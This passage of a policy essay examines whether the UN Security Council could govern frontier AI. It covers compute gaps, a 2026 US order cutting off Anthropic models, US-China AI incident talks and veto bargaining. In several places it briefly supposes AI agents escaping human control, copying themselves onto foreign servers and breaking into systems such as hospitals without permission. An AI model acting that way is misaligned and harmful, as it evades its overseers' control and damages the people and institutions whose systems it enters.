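Chinese AI companies have also rented chips in other Asian countries, which US export rules allowed until the United States tightened them in autumn 2026. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, but Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China could make up the difference by using more chips, if it can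 manufacture and power enough of them.

This imbalance would complicate any limit on training. A cap on computing power would constrain the American companies first, so an American president could easily say it favors China. A freeze on new models would preserve the American lead, so China would be agreeing to stay behind if it voted in favor.

Europe has much less computing power. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The company plans to have one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

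### Britain: a testing institute and an American-owned laboratory

Britain's main strength is its ability to test other countries' models. Its AI Security Institute was among the outside evaluators that tested Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, before Anthropic released them in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. British officials can therefore learn what a leading model does before most governments know it exists.

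Britain's AI Security Institute has access to models from companies such as Anthropic, so in a crisis Britain could tell the other fourteen members of the Council whether a company's account of its own model was plausible. But companies grant this access voluntarily. The institute can't order Anthropic to delay a release, and if it published something that embarrassed the company or the American government, it might have more trouble getting access to the next model.

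Google DeepMind is harder to classify. It began as a London start-up and still has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. Because DeepMind develops the Gemini models, counting by the laboratory's location could credit Britain with a model that scores 60, while counting by ownership gives Britain none. Ownership is the better guide to who could stop a release, because the parent company is in California and can run a model from data centres anywhere. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) that Google stressed its work with the American government on pre-release testing when it announced Gemini 4 Carbon.

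Britain has some power over DeepMind, since Parliament could regulate what the company's researchers do in London. That power might matter if an experiment were too dangerous to run at all. But if Britain used it as a threat, Google would probably move the work abroad.

### France and Mistral

Unlike Britain, France has a developer of its own, Mistral. The French government could tell Mistral to test or withhold a model, subject to European law, and no foreign parent company could overrule the government. But Mistral relies on Nvidia for its chips, and in 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, became its largest shareholder.

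France could do more about misuse than Mistral's general ranking suggests. According to Downing, Large 4's best result was on a cyber test, and Mistral advertises that the model will do security work that many closed models refuse. Mistral released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on 29 October. Attackers can download them too, so any French restraint would have to come before a release.

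The European Union's position is similar to France's. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that more than 100 experts consulted by the AI Office concluded that frontier development is concentrated largely outside the EU. They regarded weaker models as an imperfect substitute for frontier ones, but thought Europe had substantial leverage through its market, its regulation and its strength in some parts of the supply chain. France can use that leverage only together with the EU's 26 other governments.

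### Russia

Russia has AI companies, notably Sber and Yandex, but they serve mainly Russian users, and since 2022 sanctions have made it hard for them to buy advanced chips.

Russia has no frontier developer, but its cooperation would still be valuable, and would matter more than its veto. Anyone in Russia can download a Chinese open-weight model and misuse it, and Russian intelligence services might try to steal an American one. If AI agents escaped human control and copied themselves onto Russian servers, only Russian authorities could lawfully switch those servers off.

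### The American restriction of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited national security and used export controls, which normally govern the sale of goods and technology abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

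CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg.

The order reportedly treated British and French citizens like any other foreigners, although both countries are American allies and permanent members of the Council. Their vetoes could not block the order because the Council had no part in the decision, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution against the order.

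The restriction lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again. American customers had lost access too, which may have given the US government its own reasons to end the restriction quickly. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much influence allies have in private, but it shows that a permanent seat gives a country no right to use another member's technology.

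Three days into the restriction, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, responded with *Dependence Day?* (2026). The Council said that a "kill switch" on foreign services was no longer hypothetical and called for European computing power and frontier research. It also complained that talk of existential risk was being used to justify restricting access to the best models. By September, French diplomats were themselves warning about an existential threat, so France now has to persuade other governments that a safety rule wouldn't become another way to cut them off.

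Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral pitched Large 4 to companies worried about losing access to closed models. If many governments respond as the French council did, the restriction could lead to more frontier developers, which would make a later agreement among a few governments harder to reach.

The order also showed the US government's power over frontier AI. The government often says it doesn't want to constrain American companies, but it used a letter to take a leading model away from users around the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the compliance problems would extend to any future frontier model that officials consider a national security concern. Export controls limit who may use a model, but they don't make a company train it safely.

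### Essential suppliers without a permanent seat

Several governments without a permanent seat could do more to enforce a limit on frontier AI than Britain, France or Russia could.

| Holder | What it supplies | What it could do to enforce a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips, through the manufacturer TSMC | Stop making chips for a developer that broke the limit |
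| Netherlands | The machines that print the finest chip patterns, which only ASML makes | Refuse to sell or service them |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Withhold memory |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Control their export |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Money, energy and sites for data centres | Inspect or close data centres on their territory |
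| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers | The models and the people who understand them | Stop training, or let testers in |

None of the governments in the table was on the Council in 2026. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states can run for elected seats, but Taiwan can't, because it isn't a UN member and China regards it as a province. A Council rule on chip production would therefore not formally bind Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. Taiwan might comply anyway, as it did with the Council's sanctions on North Korea, but China would still watch the wording closely for any hint that Taiwan was a state.

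Companies decide who may use some of the most capable cyber models, a decision one might expect governments to make. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. In tests, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, and Anthropic makes organisations apply for Mythos. This caution is sensible, but it means that a health ministry outside the United States may have to ask an American company for the best protection available, whether or not its country has a veto.

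### Does the mismatch disqualify the Council?

The Stimson Center describes the UN's procedures as products of "an era of telegrams" that now have to deal with problems moving "at the speed of algorithms". This suggests that the Council is too slow to deal with frontier AI. Its permanent seats, which date from 1945, suggest that it also has the wrong members, since anyone designing a body to restrain frontier AI today would be unlikely to choose Russia ahead of Taiwan or the Netherlands.

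A permanent member without a frontier model can still help or obstruct efforts to manage AI risk. Britain can test models, France can help enforce European rules on companies that sell there, and Russia can act against agents or thieves on its own territory. All five could also apply sanctions. But this is a better argument for consulting these governments than for giving each of them a veto, since South Korea could help too and has no veto. Russia can block a resolution because the Charter gives it that power, whether or not it has anything to contribute.

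Another reply is that AI capability changes too quickly for Council membership to follow it. The top place on the Artificial Analysis index changed hands twice between 27 October and 9 November 2026, from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 4 Carbon and then to Fable 5.2. A Council that allocated seats by such rankings would face constant disputes over them. DeepSeek's rise in January 2025 also surprised people who had thought Chinese companies were much further behind.

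But the ranking of companies changed far more than the ranking of countries. All three leaders that autumn were American, and China was already the obvious second power when DeepSeek became famous. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* still calls the United States and China "the two leading hubs for AI development". There are signs that this could eventually change. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, although the country still has more of them than any other. Such a trend would take years to produce a new frontier power.

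The mismatch seems to me too weak to disqualify the Council altogether, because the two indispensable governments, the United States and China, are both members, whereas the G7 excludes China. But Britain, France and Russia can each veto an agreement those two have reached, while most countries in the chip supply chain have no veto. This is a serious defect if the Council is meant to negotiate limits on AI training, but it matters much less if the Council is only asked to spread a rule that the United States and China already accept.

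### Would a larger Council help?

Governments have argued for decades about adding permanent seats. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan support one another's bids, and African governments want at least two permanent seats with the same veto as the five current permanent members.

None of the countries seeking permanent seats would bring a leading model to the Council. Downing reported that Mistral's model was the best outside the United States and China in October; if so, no candidate had a better one. Japan makes chipmaking equipment and chemicals, German companies supply ASML with optics and lasers, and India has many engineers and users. Of the other places important to chipmaking, the Netherlands is not a candidate, Taiwan cannot be one, and South Korea belongs to a group of countries that wants more elected seats instead of new permanent ones.

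Enlargement would therefore narrow the gap in the supply chain slightly and leave the gap in models unchanged. If the new members had vetoes, more governments could also block a limit. India, for example, already complains about controls on technology exports and might veto a resolution that tightened them.

The better argument for enlargement is that it could improve compliance. If India, Brazil and several African governments helped to write a rule, it would look less like an attempt by the leading AI powers to keep everyone else behind, and other countries might enforce it more willingly. Including these governments in drafting could achieve some of this without giving them a veto or even a permanent seat.

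Adding seats also requires a Charter amendment, which every permanent member would have to ratify. China has long opposed a permanent seat for Japan, the candidate that could contribute most on chips. The last enlargement took effect in 1965, and frontier AI will probably advance further before the next one.

Elected seats are a quicker way to bring in the missing suppliers than amending the Charter. South Korea used its 2024–2025 term to put AI on the Council's agenda. Australia, which is campaigning for a seat, told the Council in September 2025 that it would bring lessons from its own experience with the technology. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea timed their candidacies so that one of them was always serving, the Council would always have a member that knew the chip industry. But countries compete for seats within their regional groups and can't serve two terms in a row, so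 this would take more coordination than the three have shown so far.

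## Deals made outside the Council and endorsed by it

The United States and China could settle terms on frontier AI between themselves and then ask the Security Council to give those terms legal force. Governments have used the Council this way on Syria's chemical weapons, Iran's nuclear programme and Gaza. Each time, a few states worked out the substance first, and the Council endorsed it in a resolution days or weeks later.

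### Syria, Iran and Gaza

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. The American and Russian foreign ministers, John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, agreed in Geneva on 14 September on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them, set a timetable for the plan. That evening the Council unanimously endorsed the timetable in resolution 2118.

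Syria was already joining the treaty, but the resolution also bound it under the UN Charter. The Council authorised other states to remove the weapons and destroy them. They needed this permission because the treaty forbids its members to acquire or transfer chemical weapons.

The Council said it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria broke the terms, but this required another vote, which Russia could veto. Ships carried the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of Syria in June 2014. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. International investigators later found that the Syrian government had used sarin again that April. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate in the autumn.

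The five permanent members, Germany and the European Union reached a nuclear deal with Iran in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and inspections to check them, in return for relief from sanctions. Six days later the Council endorsed the deal unanimously in resolution 2231. The negotiators needed this endorsement because the Council had imposed some of the sanctions, and only it could lift them for every UN member.

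Donald Trump published a plan for Gaza in September 2025, and a ceasefire began in October. On 17 November the Council endorsed the plan in resolution 2803, with thirteen votes in favour and Russia and China abstaining. The resolution welcomed a Board of Peace to run Gaza's transition and authorised an international force there, both until the end of 2027. Several governments that might send troops had first wanted a UN mandate, which the United States could not provide alone.

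Russia had circulated a rival draft and complained that the American text gave the Council almost no control. It still didn't veto the text, partly because leading Arab governments supported it. In January 2026 Trump launched the Board of Peace, which the Council had endorsed before seeing its charter. The charter didn't mention Gaza and gave the Board a much wider role in conflicts, and the Council had little say in that expansion.

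All three resolutions dealt mainly with a government or territory that had no veto. A US-China deal on AI would mainly limit two permanent members, and the Council couldn't enforce it against either. Endorsing the deal would therefore affect mostly other states.

### The dispute over Iran's sanctions

To get around the veto, the Iran deal provided that the old sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of serious non-performance, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

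The first dispute was about who could use this mechanism. Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, but in August 2020 his administration tried to use it to restore the sanctions anyway. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because they no longer regarded the United States as a participant in the deal, and the attempt failed.

Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, complained on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, though the deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. After the Council rejected two draft resolutions to stop or delay the return of sanctions, the three governments declared the sanctions back in force on the night of 27 September.

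Iran, Russia and China said that the UN sanctions had not come back into force. They argued that the Europeans' complaint was invalid because the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had not properly completed the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had opened that procedure in 2020. On 18 October, when resolution 2231 was originally due to expire, Iran, Russia and China declared that it had ended.

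The Council's members disagreed about whether a set of binding sanctions existed, and no court was responsible for deciding. No veto had stopped the mechanism, as its drafters intended. But sanctions depend on governments enforcing them, and Russia and China, both permanent members, refused. They could also hold up the appointment of a committee chair and experts to monitor the sanctions, because members normally make such appointments by consensus.

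An AI deal with an automatic penalty could fail in the same way. If China complained that an American company had hidden an escaped agent, the United States could answer that the event didn't count as an incident or that China had failed to report one of its own. Restrictions might then be in force under the resolution while American officials ignored them.

### The US-China arrangements of September 2026

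Xi Jinping ended a three-day visit to Washington on 25 September 2026, two days after France's Council meeting on loss of control of AI. China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a separate channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

China and the United States had already held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent co-chaired the dialogue.

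ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts of the September agreement. They match closely, apart from a few differences:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
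| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of words, which falls short of adopting the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi seemed to like the term.

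On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether China was changing its position and whether a bilateral mechanism was enough. The reporter said China had long wanted broad, multilateral rules, while the new mechanism looked more like the narrow American approach. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that he described the dialogue as part of building a stable relationship between the two countries. Guo didn't say whether the mechanism was enough, and his answer left China free to pursue both UN and bilateral talks.

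### What counts as an incident

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the US-China channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, told AFP that the real questions were how the text defined an incident and who would staff each end. It is therefore unclear whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would qualify.

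Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on what would trigger the channel's use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

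The choice of threshold affects which incidents governments must report. Under Triolo's version, the United States would have had to report a break-in like the one at the Australian government database if the database had been Chinese. Under Chan's, it might not have had to, because nobody is known to have suffered serious harm. A low threshold would give each government more early warnings, but it would also require each to report many more of its own companies' mistakes.

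Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. He thought that existing AI safety institutes could supply the technical staff and that the channel's survival would depend on how well each side protected sensitive information.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described Chinese aims for November in similar terms. It said the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how fast and in what detail, and what would follow if a government failed to report one. It also called for more countries to have a voice. The commentary cites people involved in the talks, which makes it the closest thing available to a Chinese negotiating position, but it doesn't commit the government.

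### What had happened by the end of November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

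Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. The known result is the understanding on military AI that Bessent described afterwards. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's own account says only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that this account mentions no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

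Trump gave conflicting signals about going further. At the summit he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His condition was that regulation must not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Both remarks fit an agreement between two governments better than a role for the UN.

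Neither government is known to have confirmed that the next round of the dialogue took place, and the channel isn't known to be operating either. On 24 November Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the round should take up what developers must do before they release a system. Caixin, which published his article, still described the meeting as due that month. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and said the preparations were taking place within the trade talks. The United States could perhaps count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue.

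Two months is too short to call this a failure. The two governments were also speeding up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and their leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December. But Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes limits hard to discuss. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

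The Council has little to endorse yet. A resolution could welcome the channel, but so far there is only a promise to set one up.

### Why a veto sometimes fails to protect the status quo

If the two countries did agree on something stronger, Russia might let it through despite disliking it. The political scientist Erik Voeten explained why in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), which is mainly about American military action after the Cold War.

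A permanent member deciding whether to veto a resolution has to consider what other states could achieve without the Council, known as their outside option. The veto protects the status quo if no one will act without the Council, but if a powerful state can go ahead anyway, the veto stops only the resolution. In 1999 Russia would have vetoed any authorisation for NATO to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo, so NATO bombed without one. That June, Russia voted for a resolution on Kosovo's future that it would hardly have accepted before the war.

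A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI. Positions range from 0 (no common rule) to 10 (strict rules). Russia prefers 1, the United States 2, China 5, Britain 6 and France 7. Each accepts any text that is at least as close to its preferred position as the alternative is.

| State | Preferred position | Accepts if the alternative is 0 | Accepts if the alternative is 3 |
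|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| United States | 2 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| China | 5 | 0 to 10 | 3 to 7 |
| Britain | 6 | 0 to 10 | 3 to 9 |
| France | 7 | 0 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| All five | | 0 to 2 | Only 3 |

If the alternative is no rule, at 0, Russia sets the limit. Its position is 1, so any text above 2 is further from its position than no rule is. Russia would not accept such a text, so it cannot pass.

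Suppose Washington and Beijing can impose a rule at 3 by themselves. Both would want to, because 3 is closer to what each prefers than 0, which is no rule. Russia will then accept a Council text at 3. That is two steps from what Russia prefers and worse for it than having no rule, but its veto can no longer bring back 0. Britain, France and China reject anything weaker than 3, and Russia and the United States reject anything stronger, so the only text all five accept is the one Washington and Beijing had already chosen.

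In this version the other three have no influence over the content. They gain some if governments value the Council's approval for its own sake. If each would give up half a point on the scale to have the rule go through the Council, Russia and the United States would accept up to 3.5, and China, Britain and France would accept as little as 2.5. The five could then bargain over anything between 2.5 and 3.5, so Britain and France might get a slightly stricter text, or Russia might get a slightly weaker one.

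The example leaves out a great deal:

- The positions are guesses, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. They only loosely follow what the five have said in public.
- One scale can't capture disagreements over several subjects. China might accept strict testing if it got chips in return, and the United States might refuse that trade at any level of strictness.
- Everyone knows everyone else's position. Real governments bluff, and Russia might veto because it doubted that the two would go ahead alone.
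- The ten elected members are missing, although a resolution needs at least four of their votes.
- The deal is assumed to hold. A president who could walk away next year would make the alternative of 3 much less believable.

The United States and China could impose a rule on most frontier developers, because those companies are on their territory, and could put pressure on others through access to chips and models. But they couldn't make Russia switch off a server, so for an escaped agent that had reached Russia, the real alternative would be somewhere below 3.

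### What the Council could add to a US-China deal

If the Council endorsed a deal between the United States and China, its resolution could require every state to name a contact for AI emergencies and to disconnect infected machines when another government warns it about them. The two countries can't impose those duties on others through a bilateral agreement alone.

The Council could also set up a small body to receive incident reports and pass them to the states affected. Under the September arrangement, China might get a warning if an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, but the arrangement would not help Australia if the agent got into an Australian hospital's. A shared body would close part of that gap by collecting reports centrally, as the committee under resolution 1540 does with every state's reports on weapons controls.

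The legitimacy a deal gains from Council endorsement is hard to measure, but the Gaza resolution suggests that it has practical value. Some governments would agree to a request from the Council that they would refuse if it came from the United States or China alone, partly because cooperating with the Council is easier to defend at home.

Both countries nonetheless have reasons to keep a deal bilateral. One is secrecy, since a body reporting to all fifteen Council members would also share warnings about escaped AI agents with Russia.

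A bilateral deal is also easier to change or end than a resolution without an expiry date, which either country could keep in force with its veto. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 while resolution 2231, which had endorsed it, was still in force. Endorsement therefore doesn't stop a great power from leaving a deal, but it makes leaving more embarrassing and gives others a legal argument against it.

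A binding resolution would also closely resemble the global governance that the Trump administration rejects. China might welcome the UN's approval as an answer to the charge of making private deals, but the General Assembly could give that approval without creating duties for Chinese companies.

The dialogue's place in the trade talks probably matters too, because Bessent and He Lifeng can weigh concessions on AI against tariffs, investment and chips. They would lose much of that freedom if the Council's thirteen other members joined the negotiation. But a quarrel over trade could also stop the talks on AI.

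### Would other countries be ratifying a duopoly?

An elected member asked to vote for such a resolution could reasonably object that two countries had written the rules to suit themselves. The United States and China could define "dangerous model" to exclude their own companies' products but include a newcomer's. They might also cite safety to justify keeping chips and models from poorer countries. The Council would then make legally binding an arrangement that most countries had no part in.

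The reply is that the deal would exist anyway. If the United States and China can act alone, the Council's refusal to endorse their agreement doesn't give Brazil or Kenya a better one. A vote at least gives other governments something to bargain with, because any seven elected members can defeat the resolution by abstaining. In return for their votes, they could ask for access to the incident reports, technical help or a say in how the Council defines a dangerous model. Yuyuan Tantian's call for more countries to be heard suggests that at least some people on the Chinese side would not object to this in principle.

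This reply is weaker than it first looks. In Voeten's model, other states can extract concessions only to the extent that the two leading powers want the Council's approval. If the two governments would be nearly as happy without a resolution, threatening seven abstentions gives other states very little leverage. The two governments would want approval most when a rule needs other countries' cooperation, as with infected servers or data centres abroad, and least when it concerns only their own companies.

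Whether other governments should endorse a deal between the United States and China depends on what it contains. An agreement to warn everyone about escaped AI agents would benefit countries with no frontier developer, and they would have little reason to reject it just because two powers drafted it. A cap on training, however, could lock in the American and Chinese lead for as long as it lasted. Other governments would be right to ask for substantial concessions in exchange, such as guaranteed access to models and an expiry date that the two could not extend alone.
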